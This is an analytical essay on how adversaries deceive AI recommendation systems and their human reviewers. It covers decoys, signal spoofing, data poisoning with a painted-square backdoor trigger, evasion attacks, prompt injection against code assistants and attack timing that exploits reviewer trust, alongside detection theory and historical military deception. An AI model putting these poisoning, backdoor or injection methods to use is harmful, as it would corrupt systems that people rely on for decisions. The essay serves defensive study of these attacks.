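# Adversarial deception against AI recommendation systems and the limits of human review

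## Candidates, reviewers and ways to deceive the machine

Many AI systems search more data than people could read and pick out the items that seem to matter, but leave the formal decision to a person. Software that ranks, flags or recommends options in this way is a decision-support system. Each item it puts forward, whether a military target, a product, a diagnosis, a job applicant or a line of code, is a candidate. The reviewer is the person who approves or rejects candidates before anyone acts on them. An adversary can try to steer the outcome by planting false objects, signals or data, so that wrong candidates reach the reviewer or right ones never do. Armies, hospitals and companies often count on the reviewer to catch this, but how often reviewers succeed depends a good deal on what they have to notice.

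### From sensor data to a strike

In an invented example, an AI system searches satellite and drone images for missile launchers and lists 40 suspected ones, ranked by confidence. An officer must approve or refuse a strike on each, and some of the 40 are inflatable. The elements of this example exist today. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes inflatable tanks and fighter jets that Russia buys from Chinese factories for a few hundred dollars. *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express), published the same week, reports that Ukrainian drone operators found dummy weapons in plain view near working equipment that was much better concealed.

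*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on American military AI, describes the kind of chain the officer works in. Software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, which a commander weighs with a military lawyer available. In outline, the chain runs from data to a trained model, a ranked list, a reviewer and then an action.

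A decoy enters this chain before any sensor has recorded anything. The camera works and the image is authentic, but the object in it is a balloon. A spoofed signal enters at the sensor, where the receiver picks up a real transmission with false content, such as the radio traffic of a launcher battery that does not exist. Poisoned data enters through the model, perhaps months earlier, among the pictures used to train it to recognise launchers. The adversary does not have to tamper with anything on the officer's desk, because the ranking, the confidence figure and the cropped image all come from upstream, where the deception has already taken place. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that decision-support systems in general "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

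Military deceivers have long thought about chains of this kind. The 2012 US joint manual on military deception, *JP 3-13.4*, treats the enemy's surveillance system as a conduit that carries a false story to the target, a decision maker with the authority to act on it. The US Army's manual, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), adds that every conduit has filters, which change the information on its way. An image-recognition model fits that description well. Research on attacks against AI developed around a more limited goal, changing the model's output. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, object that where a person decides, an attack that fools the model is "only halfway successful", and that the research literature almost never examines whether the attack also deceives the person.

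*JP 3-13.4* also says that deception aims to make the enemy act, or fail to act, and that false belief alone is worth little. A strike on a balloon therefore serves the deceiver even if the officer had private doubts and approved it to be safe. The deceiver also gains when an officer who has heard about the balloons dismisses a real launcher. According to the manual, one possible effect of deception is that adversaries come to doubt their own intelligence systems.

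### What each attack requires

A decoy is a false object or signature made to pass for a real one. Under the definition in *JP 3-13.4*, it may "deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". The deceiver does not have to touch anything that belongs to the enemy, but needs a field, a pump to inflate the decoy and some control over what else is visible there. The deceiver also needs to know which wavelengths the enemy's sensors use and what a launcher looks like in each. A convincing decoy has to look right to radar and other sensors as well as to the eye, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. It should also cost less than the equipment it imitates, and take less effort to set up than the enemy spends on detecting or destroying it. A decoy can therefore be worthwhile even when the officer sees through it, because examining it takes up the officer's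 time.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as true. Admiralty (2025), the British publisher of nautical charts, contrasts it with jamming, which blocks the signal, so the navigator at least knows that something is wrong. Spoofing instead makes the instrument show a false position. The attacker must reach the receiver with a transmitter and know the format of the signal. The system that ships use to broadcast their identity and position has no authentication, so an attacker with cheap equipment can make a nonexistent ship appear on the map. Spoofing satellite navigation takes more care. In one common method, the attacker broadcasts a copy in step with the genuine signal, slowly raises its power until the receiver follows the copy, and then shifts the position.

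The false signal can also be a human voice. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call because the Russians were listening. He only had to know that someone was listening. A single device can also be both a decoy and the source of a spoofed signal. *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (Griessel, 2026) describes the American ADM-160, a physical object in the air that makes radar track aircraft that do not exist.

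Data poisoning means planting false or crafted data in what a system learns from or looks up. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's catalogue of such attacks, sorts poisoning by purpose. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, and the model's owner can usually see the damage in routine accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen items. Backdoor poisoning ties a wrong answer to a trigger. To plant a backdoor in the launcher system, an attacker could add training pictures that show launchers with a small painted square and are labelled "truck". The model would learn to associate the square with trucks, and crews in the field could later paint it on real launchers so that the model misclassifies them.

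To use the backdoor, an attacker must alter both the training data and the scene in front of the camera. The other forms require access only to the training data, or part of it. In some versions the attacker can change the pictures but not their labels. Mislabelling pictures takes little knowledge of the model, but choosing the most damaging pictures may require a copy of the model and its data, or a substitute the attacker builds.

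An evasion attack leaves training alone and alters an input at the time of use, so that a trained model misjudges it. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the image of a real launcher and *t* for the label that the attacker wants, say "truck". The attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the cases by what the attacker knows:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole model and can calculate how much each pixel moves its score.
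- In a black-box attack the attacker can at most submit images and read the answers, and has to find *δ* by repeated queries, or else build a substitute model and hope that what fools the substitute also fools the original.
- Gray-box attacks lie between these, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its learned parameters.

An enemy will seldom be able to query a military targeting system, so it is more likely to develop its attack on a substitute model. It must also get the change into the system's input. On a battlefield the enemy does not control the pixels, so it has to use physical materials such as paint, panels or netting.

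An officer can correct the machine's mistakes more easily when they come from evasion than when they come from good decoys. An evasive pattern exploits peculiarities of the model, and a person who looks at the same picture often sees nothing odd and still recognises a launcher. A good decoy imitates the launcher itself, so the officer may fall for exactly the items that fooled the machine. Writing about evasion in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that a person working alongside the machine should be able to notice and correct an attack, because people can easily tell that a turtle is not a rifle, whatever noise an attacker has added to the picture. This is reasonable for altered pixels, but it does not carry over to a balloon with the right shape, heat and radar return, or to a false position report that the officer cannot check independently.

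### The same chain outside war

An online shop ranks products, a shopper reviews the top of the list, and the action is a purchase. In a shilling attack, a seller can try to raise a poor lamp's rank by opening fake accounts and rating it highly. This is a form of poisoning because the shop computes the ranking from ratings, and the seller needs access only to the sign-up page.

Scan-reading software marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and a radiologist confirms or dismisses them before anyone treats the patient. An intruder in the hospital's image store could alter a scan so that the software misses a tumour, which would be evasion, or add a tumour that is not there, which would be a decoy.

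A code assistant proposes lines that a programmer accepts or deletes. An attacker can publish flawed code where the model's makers will collect it for training. The attacker can also hide an instruction in a document that the assistant will read, and the language model then follows it. This second method, called prompt injection, requires control of only the document.

The settings differ in how much the reviewer can see beyond the list. A radiologist has the whole scan and can look where the software marked nothing, but an officer cannot search a province by eye, and a shopper will not read a million listings. The settings also differ in how quickly people must decide and how much is at stake, and Fan and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to these differences. Where people accept suggestions without much thought, as with film recommendations, attackers can use crude and frequent manipulations.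 Slow and costly decisions, such as loan approvals, call for subtler ones. In emergency triage, attackers can rely on time pressure.

### Three tasks for the reviewer

Saying that the officer "caught the deception" can mean that the officer noticed an item was fake, rejected a wrong recommendation for whatever reason, or noticed a launcher that the machine left off the list. Some invented numbers show how much these can differ.

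Suppose 12 of the 40 candidates are inflatables, 4 are fuel trucks that the model mistook for launchers without any enemy deception, and 24 are working launchers. Six more launchers are hidden under netting nearby and are not on the list. The officer marks 9 of the inflatables as fakes, wrongly marks 2 working launchers as fakes, and approves strikes on the other 29 candidates.

Three rates describe this performance. The base rate is the share of reviewed items that are manipulated, here 12 in 40, or 30%. The detection rate is the share of manipulated items that the reviewer correctly identifies, here 9 in 12, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that the reviewer wrongly calls manipulated, here 2 in 28, or about 7%. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who called all 40 items manipulated would score 100% on both.

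This officer spots balloons fairly well but approved strikes on all 4 fuel trucks. The trucks are real, so skill at spotting fakes would not have prevented those strikes. The officer rejected 9 of the 16 wrong recommendations on the list, or 56%. The officer found none of the 6 hidden launchers, and neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate would have changed if there had been 60.

A reviewer can also refuse correctly without detecting the deception. Suppose the enemy puts all 12 balloons around a clinic, and the officer's orders forbid strikes near clinics. The officer refuses all 12 strikes while believing the balloons are real launchers. The log of approvals and refusals looks excellent, but the detection rate is zero. If the enemy moves the balloons to an open field next week, the officer will approve all 12 strikes. A record of good refusals is therefore weak evidence that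 a reviewer can recognise deception, unless someone also asked for the reasons.

An officer can judge an inflatable by studying its entry on the list, but a launcher that the software missed under a net has no entry. The officer can find it only by going back to images that the software has already passed over. Danks sees this as the limit of his own recommendation. Surveillance produces more data than people can process, so software filters it first, sometimes on the sensor itself, which may not keep the original picture. As a result, a person who would have recognised the launcher immediately never sees the image. Placing visible dummies beside well-hidden equipment, as Defense Express reported, adds to the same problem. An officer could correctly reject every dummy but, having spent the morning on them, miss the real weapon nearby.

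Part of these failures comes from relying on the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also attribute both errors to this bias. It would be an error of commission to approve a strike on a fuel truck because it is listed as a launcher, and an error of omission not to look under the netting because nothing there is listed.

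Skitka's account of commission errors covers both people who follow advice without checking it against other information and people who follow it despite seeing contrary information. More time or better access to the raw images might help the officer who never checked, but it would do less for the officer who saw the truck's fuel tank and still deferred to the list.

However, officers don't always approve a balloon because of automation bias. If the decoy is so good that the officer would have taken it for a launcher without the software, the machine's advice made no difference, and the fault lies in the evidence given to both. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to show the same balloon to officers working without the machine's list.

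## Detection theory and the value of a second look

A detection rate depends both on how different decoys and real launchers look to the officer and on how much suspicion the officer needs before rejecting one. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It applies to any yes-or-no judgement on uncertain evidence.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose each candidate gives the officer some degree of suspicion, a point on a line from "certainly real" to "certainly fake". Decoys produce more suspicion on average than launchers, but both vary, because a real launcher can look like rubber in odd light and a good decoy can look like steel. The two groups form overlapping bell curves along the line, so no rule can separate them perfectly. The officer picks a threshold, called the criterion, and rejects everything above it as fake. The share of decoys above the criterion is the detection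 rate *h*, and the share of launchers above it is the false-alarm rate *f*.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The officer in the earlier example detected 75% of the inflatables and wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine items, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. A d′ of zero would mean the officer was guessing. If the same officer became suspicious enough to detect 90% of the inflatables while d′ stayed at 2.1, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 20%.

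Telling the officer that the enemy uses inflatables moves the criterion but leaves the curves where they were, because the warning gives a reason to be suspicious sooner without explaining how an inflatable differs from a launcher. A tip that the inflatables show no engine heat could move the curves apart, if the officer has a thermal image to check.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, show the difference with airport security officers. Thirty-one officers inspected 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. For half of the test they worked as usual. For the other half they were told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The analysis left out ten officers who barely changed their behaviour. The rest found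 90% of the items they knew from training, up from 79%, but their false alarms rose from 9% to 25% and their sensitivity did not improve. They also took longer to correctly clear a harmless bag, about 11 seconds instead of 7.

Their sensitivity even fell, from 2.25 to 2.01, when calculated with the formula above. Sterchi and colleagues attribute this drop to the formula's assumption that the two curves are equally wide. Prohibited items differ a lot in how hard they are to see, so their curve is wider. d_a, a measure that allows for unequal widths, stayed level at 2.03 and 2.08. Decoys also range from crude to excellent, so a small difference in d′ between a cautious reviewer and a trusting one may not reflect a real difference in sensitivity.

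Training can have the same effect as a warning. In the online game Bad News, players spread misinformation to learn its techniques. Early evaluations found that players trusted false headlines less after the game. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that a reanalysis of the available data found, in all but two cases, that players had become more sceptical of both true and false headlines and no better at telling them apart. One exception was a large Indian study in which all participants saw the same set of headlines before the game and a second set after it. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets between participants, in a study of 150 Indians, the improvement disappeared.

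### What review does to a list

Suppose an area contains *D* decoys and *R* real objects, and the machine flags a share *a* of the decoys and a share *r* of the real objects. The reviewer then removes a share *h* of the listed decoys and a share *f* of the listed real objects. Among the candidates that the reviewer approves, the share of decoys is

*D*·*a*·(1−*h*) / [*D*·*a*·(1−*h*) + *R*·*r*·(1−*f*)]

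Review multiplies the number of decoys per real object by (1−*h*)/(1−*f*), where *h* is the fraction of decoys the reviewer rejects and *f* is the fraction of real objects the reviewer rejects. If the two fractions are equal, the list gets shorter but that ratio stays the same.

In an example with invented numbers, the machine scans 900 real launchers and 100 decoys. It flags 90% of the launchers and 60% of the decoys, so it lists 870 candidates, of which 60 (6.9%) are decoys. The table shows how four kinds of review would change this list.

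| Review | *h* | *f* | Decoys approved | Launchers rejected | Decoys as share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60 | 0 | 6.9% |
| Ordinary reviewer | 45% | 7.6% | 33 | 62 | 4.2% |
| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion | 65% | 17.8% | 21 | 145 | 3.1% |
| Fooled by the same decoys as the machine | 20% | 7.6% | 48 | 62 | 6.0% |

The ordinary reviewer's two rates come from *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which radiologists tried to pick out synthetic X-rays. The rates for launchers would probably differ, but these were measured in trained people. This reviewer removes 27 decoys and 62 launchers, so about 70% of the rejected items are genuine. False alarms outnumber catches because the list contains far more launchers than decoys. With 10 decoys in the area instead of 100,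 the reviewer would still reject 62 launchers but would catch only about three decoys.

The ordinary reviewer has a d′ of about 1.3. With the stricter criterion, the same reviewer removes 12 more decoys and loses 83 more launchers. Whether that is an improvement depends on what each mistake costs. The best rule is to reject a candidate when the evidence favours "decoy" by at least this factor:

(launchers on the list / decoys on the list) × (cost of rejecting a launcher / cost of approving a decoy)

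By this rule, the ordinary criterion suits an officer who considers a strike on a decoy about five times as bad as a missed launcher, and the stricter one suits an officer who considers it nine to ten times as bad.

The table does not include the 90 launchers that the machine never listed, and no value of *h* or *f* would add them. Time also limits the review. At 20 seconds per candidate, the list takes 4.8 hours to review. At five minutes each, it takes 72.5 hours, or about nine working days for one officer.

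The formula does not distinguish between calling an item fake and rejecting it. Its detection rate must also be the rate for decoys that got past the machine. An experiment that shows people a full set of fakes includes decoys the machine would have caught, so it measures a different rate.

### When the reviewer and the machine make the same mistakes

The last row of the table shows how much this matters. Suppose the reviewer would detect 45 of the 100 decoys if shown all of them. The machine leaves 40 decoys off its list, perhaps the crude ones, and the reviewer would have caught 33 of those. Of the 60 on the list, the reviewer catches only 12. The detection rate is therefore 45% over all the decoys but 20% over those on the list, and review lowers the share of decoys only from 6.9% to 6.0%.

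This is correlated error, the tendency of the reviewer to be fooled by the same items that fooled the machine. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a standard formula for it. If the machine errs with probability *e*_M, the human with probability *e*_H, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

P(both err) = *e*_M·*e*_H + *ρ*·√[*e*_M(1−*e*_M)·*e*_H(1−*e*_H)]

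In the example, 60% of the decoys fool the machine and 55% fool the human. If their errors were independent, 33% of the decoys would fool both. In the last row 48% do, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation threshold above which no confidence weighting of the two judgements beats the better judge alone. However, its simple version is exact only for judges who do little better than chance, so it should not be applied to most working reviewers.

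Errors correlate when the two judges rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model evidence as a collection of cues, such as the shape of a launcher's cab or the tracks behind it. The overlap *λ* is the share of the machine's cues that the human already has. For a human and a machine that are equally good, their model implies that the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

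d′ × √[2/(1+*λ*)]

If the machine and the person are each right 80% of the time alone, together they can reach 88% when they use entirely different cues and 83% when they share half of them. If they share all their cues, they stay at 80%, however carefully the person looks. An officer who studies the same cropped image that the machine scored may be close to this last case. A radar track or a report from someone near the site would add new cues.

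The formula gives the best case, in which the person knows how much their evidence overlaps with the machine's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who doesn't know this and so takes the machine's agreement as independent confirmation. An officer might think, "I see a launcher and the software sees one too", when both have reacted to the same painted cab. Kong and colleagues find that if such a person trusts the machine fully and more than half of its cues overlap with the person's own, a more capable machine can make the person's decisions *less* accurate, because the person counts more evidence twice.

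In ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, participants gave the model's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap in evidence was too small to show whether they also counted some of it twice. Nobody was attacking the model, and such distrust could be useful if someone were.

Measurements on ordinary pictures suggest that people and machines share some errors, but fewer than people share with each other. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 960 questions about images from 153 people and 20 AI models, though some of the people answered only part of the set in a different format. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The closest pairings of a model with a group of people reached about 0.4. A single person agreed with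 the majority of the others at 0.63 when everyone knew the question in advance and could look as long as they liked. If an overlap of 0.4 held for decoys, the reviewer in the example would detect about 29% of those on the list, and 5.4% of approvals would be decoys.

Extra time made people more accurate in this study. When they knew the question in advance, they answered 81% correctly at their own pace and 69% after an 80-millisecond glimpse. But the stronger models' errors were, on average, most similar to those of people who answered at their own pace. More time per candidate may therefore improve detection overall more than it improves detection of the decoys that fooled the machine.

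Running the same model again helps even less. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) reports that when AI models had to click on the right spot in an image, a second run of the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the first run's errors. Disagreement between two runs of GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while disagreement with a different model exposed 14. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

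A second look at the same image can be valuable when the machine reacts to something that people ignore. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared children, adults and image classifiers on distorted pictures. On a scale like kappa, agreement in errors was 0.36 between people of different ages but only 0.13 between people and models. The models are several years old, so the gap may have narrowed since. An evasion attack is designed to widen this gap. If the 60 false candidates were trucks with a pattern that only the software mistakes for a launcher, and the officer recognised 95% of them as trucks, 3 would still be approved and the false share of approvals would fall to 0.4%.

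### How a reviewer changes the attack

An adversary who knows that a person will check the list therefore has a reason to use decoys that fool people too. Fan and colleagues argue that the adversary should also change the timing of attacks. In their model, a person adopts the machine's answer while they trust it and decides alone once they have lost trust. Each visible error lowers trust, and each good answer restores some of it. An attack may therefore lead the person to ignore the machine when the next attack comes, a risk the adversary would not face with a fully automatic system.

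Suppose an attacker can attack only one of ten successive tasks. Fan and colleagues set the machine's normal error rate at 20% and the human's at 10%. If the attack comes first, the person loses trust in the machine and handles the other nine tasks alone. By their formula, about 19% of the ten decisions are then wrong on average. If the attack comes last, the person has followed the less accurate machine until then, and 28% are wrong. When the simulated attacker could choose how many tasks to attack, it did best with two attacks, one at the start and one at the end, after trust had recovered.

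The general argument is sound, but the result that two attacks are best depends on the assumptions. Fan and colleagues assume that an attack never deceives the human and that the human's and the machine's errors are independent, which excludes decoys good enough to fool a person too. Their attacker knows the whole system, including how the person's trust changes. Their derivation assumes that trust closely follows the latest result, whereas their simulation gives past trust 80% of the weight. Trust can fall only if the person finds out about the error. An officer who never learns that last week's target was a balloon has no reason to trust the software less, so the attacker doesn't need to limit the number of attacks.

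Game theorists have studied the wider contest between deceiver and detector, mostly for computer networks, where defenders plant decoy machines to mislead intruders. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a sender who knows whether an object is real and chooses what to present it as. A detector sometimes warns the receiver of a deception before the receiver acts. In this model, detectors with a high detection rate encourage honesty more than detectors with a low false-alarm rate do.

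More surprisingly, they find that deceivers sometimes benefit from a highly accurate detector. *Deception by Design* (2015) had already reported this possibility. It could happen if a receiver with no means of checking ignores every message, while a receiver with a good detector believes whatever passes. For example, shoppers might avoid a marketplace full of fake lamps and return once it starts to screen sellers. The few fakes that get through would then sell better than before.

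These games simplify the deceiver's side. In *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), the deceiver loses nothing by sending a false message, and the detector has fixed error rates. A deceiver may be able to worsen those rates. *Game of Travesty* (2023) models a person who hunts for decoys while the deceiver manipulates how that person perceives the signals. At a given false-alarm rate, the person detects fewer decoys than a fully rational observer would, so sensitivity itself has dropped. The paper derives this result mathematically and reports no experiment on people.

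Physical decoys do cost something, but often very little compared with the weapons they attract. Let *k* be the price of a decoy and *M* the price of the missile that a successful one wastes. Each decoy wastes *a*·(1−*h*)·*M* on average, so it pays for itself unless the reviewer's detection rate exceeds

1 − *k*/(*a*·*M*)

If an inflatable decoy costs $500, in line with the prices of the Chinese-made ones, and a missile costs $100,000 (an invented figure), each inflatable wastes $33,000 worth of missiles on average at the ordinary reviewer's rates. The reviewer would have to detect more than 99% of the listed decoys to make them a poor investment, or 67% if each decoy cost $20,000. The calculation leaves out the officer's time.

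It can also favour poor decoys over good ones. Suppose a $5,000 model fools the machine 90% of the time and the reviewer detects 20% of those listed. The model wastes $72,000 on average, while ten of the $500 inflatables cost the same in total and waste $330,000. The better model makes sense when the deceiver is limited by crews or places to put decoys rather than by money.

Cheap decoys also let the deceiver change the base rate. If the enemy puts out 1,000 inflatables instead of 100, the list grows to 1,410 candidates, and reviewing them at five minutes each takes 117.5 hours. An officer who keeps the ordinary criterion approves 330 decoys, 31% of all approvals. An officer who knows about the extra decoys should become stricter. With the same sensitivity and the same weight on each kind of mistake, the best criterion now rejects 95% of the listed decoys but also 63% of the listed launchers,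 or about 510 instead of 62. The extra 900 inflatables cost $450,000 and protect about 450 more launchers, at about $1,000 per launcher, because the officer responds sensibly to them. Greater sensitivity would undo most of this protection. If independent evidence raised d′ from 1.3 to 3, the officer's best criterion would reject only about 14% of the listed launchers.

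## What the record of military deception shows about human analysts

The officer in these calculations has a few minutes per candidate and little to check it against. Intelligence staffs in earlier wars often had months. They could compare photographs with intercepted radio traffic and agents' reports, and they knew the enemy was trying to fool them. Deceivers still usually succeeded in the cases historians have recorded, although those records probably make the victims look worse than they were.

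### Hiding, showing and reinforcing

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, two American scholars, divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false. A deceiver can hide a launcher by blending it into its surroundings, disguising it as a truck, or creating so much confusion that nobody can locate it precisely. To show something false, the deceiver can copy something real, invent something new, or draw attention to another place. Most operations combine hiding and showing. In the battles Whaley studied, concealed installations appeared 47 times and dummy installations 44 times.

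Hiding is easier because people are poor at noticing gaps in the evidence. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), former CIA officer Richards Heuer describes an experiment in which experts received a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system. Some received a version with branches missing. They should have spotted the omissions easily but did not, and their judgements suffered. Heuer concluded that a deceiver loses less by leaving evidence out than by planting evidence that looks wrong.

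Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), writing at the US Naval Postgraduate School, classified deceptions by their effect on the victim's beliefs. Some increase ambiguity, so that the victim hesitates or spreads forces over several places, while misleading deceptions reduce ambiguity by making the victim confident of something false. The US Army makes the same distinction in its 2019 manual. In the extracts published by the Federation of American Scientists, the manual recommends increasing ambiguity for indecisive commanders who avoid risk, and misleading strong-minded ones, which leaves them "especially certain and very wrong".

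Deceptions usually build on something the victim already believes. Magruder's principle holds that it is easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to change it. The principle is named after John B. Magruder, a Confederate general who held Yorktown, Virginia, against a much larger Union army in 1862. Magruder repeatedly marched the same troops within view of the enemy. The Union commander, George McClellan, already believed he was outnumbered, and he began a siege.

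Part of the principle follows from ordinary probability. Suppose analysts put the odds at 4 to 1 that an invasion will come at Calais and not in Normandy. They then receive a report that points to Normandy. A genuine source would send such a report half the time if Normandy was the target and a tenth of the time if Calais was. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two likelihoods:

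(4/1) × (0.1/0.5) = 4/5

Normandy is now slightly more likely than Calais. But suppose the analysts think there is an even chance that the enemy controls the source, and that a controlled source would send the report half the time whatever the target. The probability of the report if the target is Calais then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the odds become 4 to 1.7 in favour of Calais, so a reasonable suspicion leaves the analysts 71% confident in the wrong target.

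### Decoy airfields and fires, 1940–41

In 1940 Britain built dummy airfields to draw German bombers away from real ones. The daytime sites imitated small satellite airfields, while the night sites consisted mainly of lights. An official British count up to 19 September 1940 covers attacks on both the decoys and the real stations that had them.

| | Attacks on decoys | Attacks on the real stations | Share of attacks that fell on decoys |
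|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 13 | 27 | 33% |
| By night | 95 | 34 | 74% |

NCAP's *Decoys*, from Scotland's national archive of aerial photographs, also reports that decoys rarely fooled bomber crews by day but could do so at night. However, the daytime figure does not show what share of the dummies German crews recognised. The British officials who compiled the count pointed out that the daytime sites had no buildings, and that the Germans seldom bombed real satellite airfields either. Crews who mistook a dummy for a real airfield might still have chosen to bomb a nearby airfield with hangars.

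The night sites were nearly all alike, and officials planned to vary the lighting before German crews learned to recognise it. The sites kept drawing bombs, and according to the Kent Archaeological Society's *Discovering Kent’s wartime airfields that never were*, nearly 150 of them had drawn 521 attacks by the end of the war.

Decoy fires came next, and they exploited how German bombers found cities. In Basil Collier's official history, the chapter *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications* describes the raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940. A specialist unit, Kampfgeschwader 100, flew ahead along radio beams and started fires that guided the rest. British ground crews could therefore let the leading aircraft pass, then light fires in open country to mislead those behind. Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light* traces this idea to the First World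 War. By March 1941 more than 100 decoy fire sites were working.

The later crews were rather like a reviewer with a machine's list. Someone else had already selected the target, and a fire on the ground looked like confirmation. They could still look for a river or a coastline, but on a dark night they had few other cues.

The decoy fires seem to have worked almost perfectly at Portsmouth on the night of 17 April 1941. Pen & Sword's *Deceiving Hitler's Bombers* reports that only eight of the bombs dropped by the 144 aircraft sent against the city hit it. Most of the others fell around a decoy or in the sea. Nye's *That time the British burned down fake cities to fool German bombers* repeats an official estimate that decoys diverted 730 raids during the war, and adds that historians have debated how well they worked.

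Such a total is hard to settle because bombers also missed without decoys. About 60 of the 509 aircraft sent to Coventry did not bomb it, despite bright moonlight. The next night Germany sent 16 more, and in poor weather fewer than half arrived. Some of the bombs in British fields therefore came from crews who were lost. Crews that recognised a decoy and flew on to the city also left no crater beside it, so a count of craters includes the reviewers' failures but none of their successes.

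### Operation Fortitude, 1944

German intelligence officers trying to work out where the Allies would invade France had far more time than bomber crews did. To mislead them, the Allies mounted Operation Fortitude, which feigned threats to Norway and, above all, the Pas-de-Calais, the stretch of French coast nearest to England. After the Normandy landings on 6 June, the Allies presented them as a diversion from a larger landing still to come.

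According to figures Whaley compiled, Germany had 59 divisions in the west on the day of the landings and 18 in Norway and Denmark. The Allies had seven ashore and 31 in Britain. About twenty of the German divisions guarded the coast around the Pas-de-Calais, and most were still there a month later, while the battle for France went on in Normandy.

Not all of these German deployments were due to deception. The Pas-de-Calais offered the shortest crossing and the shortest road to Germany, so a careful German commander would have kept troops there anyway. The same seems true of Norway and Denmark. Fortitude may have helped to keep German divisions there, but it was not why Germany first sent them. Germany had 16 divisions in the two countries in January 1944, 18 in June and 17 in January 1945, long after the landing in France had made an invasion of Norway unlikely.

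The Balkans provide an even clearer warning against attributing every mistake to deception. German strength there grew from 7 divisions in May 1943 to 28 in June 1944, partly to fight partisans and partly to meet an Allied landing that never came. Whaley looked for a British deception behind this buildup but found no direct evidence of one, apart from a feint against Greece before the invasion of Sicily. The Germans may have fooled themselves into expecting a landing.

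What Fortitude did achieve was to get a false order of battle accepted, that is, a false list of the Allied units and their positions. At its centre stood the First US Army Group, supposedly under General George Patton and waiting in south-east England. Several things protected this list from scrutiny:

- It mixed real formations with invented ones, so when German analysts checked part of it they could find that it was true.
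- German aircraft could seldom photograph southern England, which left agents and radio traffic as the main sources. The Allies staged the radio traffic, and British intelligence controlled the agents. Reports that seemed to confirm one another came from the same authors.
- Analysts built the list up one unit at a time. To remove a division they needed evidence that it did not exist, and such evidence is much harder to find than a report that it does.
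- The landing in Normandy did not refute the story, because an attack on Calais could always come next week.

German trust in the double agents proved almost impossible to destroy. Heuer, drawing on John Masterman's history of the British double-agent system, recounts that the British once deliberately tried to expose one of their controlled agents, hoping to make the others look more reliable. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, whatever he did under British direction.

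The deception did not need to be exceptionally polished. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) cites a description of the British planners as working like college students playing a hoax. The German analysts had many cues but did not know that the overlap between them, in the earlier formula for shared evidence, was close to 1. Extra months of study brought them more reports from the same few people.

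### Whaley's count

Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) was the first large attempt to count how often deception works, which single cases cannot show. He searched the standard and official histories of sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968 for every case in which strategic surprise, strategic deception or both had opened a war, a campaign or a major battle, and found 68. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples and 53 operations in which neither surprise nor deception occurred.

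He defined deception by the attacker's intention to mislead and surprise by the victim's failure to foresee the attack. One could therefore occur without the other:

| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and surprise | 50 | 25 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |

Surprise followed 50 of the 57 strategic deceptions, or 88%, and 25 of the 28 tactical ones. Heuer puts Whaley's success rate slightly higher, at 91%, and adds that 79% of the cases exploited something the victim already believed. Skill in deceiving others gave little protection against being deceived. The British, whom Whaley ranked among the masters of deception, kept preparing for a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it, because a fairly crude campaign of false signs made the threat still seem real.

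These rates are probably too high because Whaley depended on what historians had written, and historians can easily miss or omit a deception that the enemy ignored. If five failures went unrecorded for each of the seven he listed, the success rate for strategic deception would fall from 88% to 54%.

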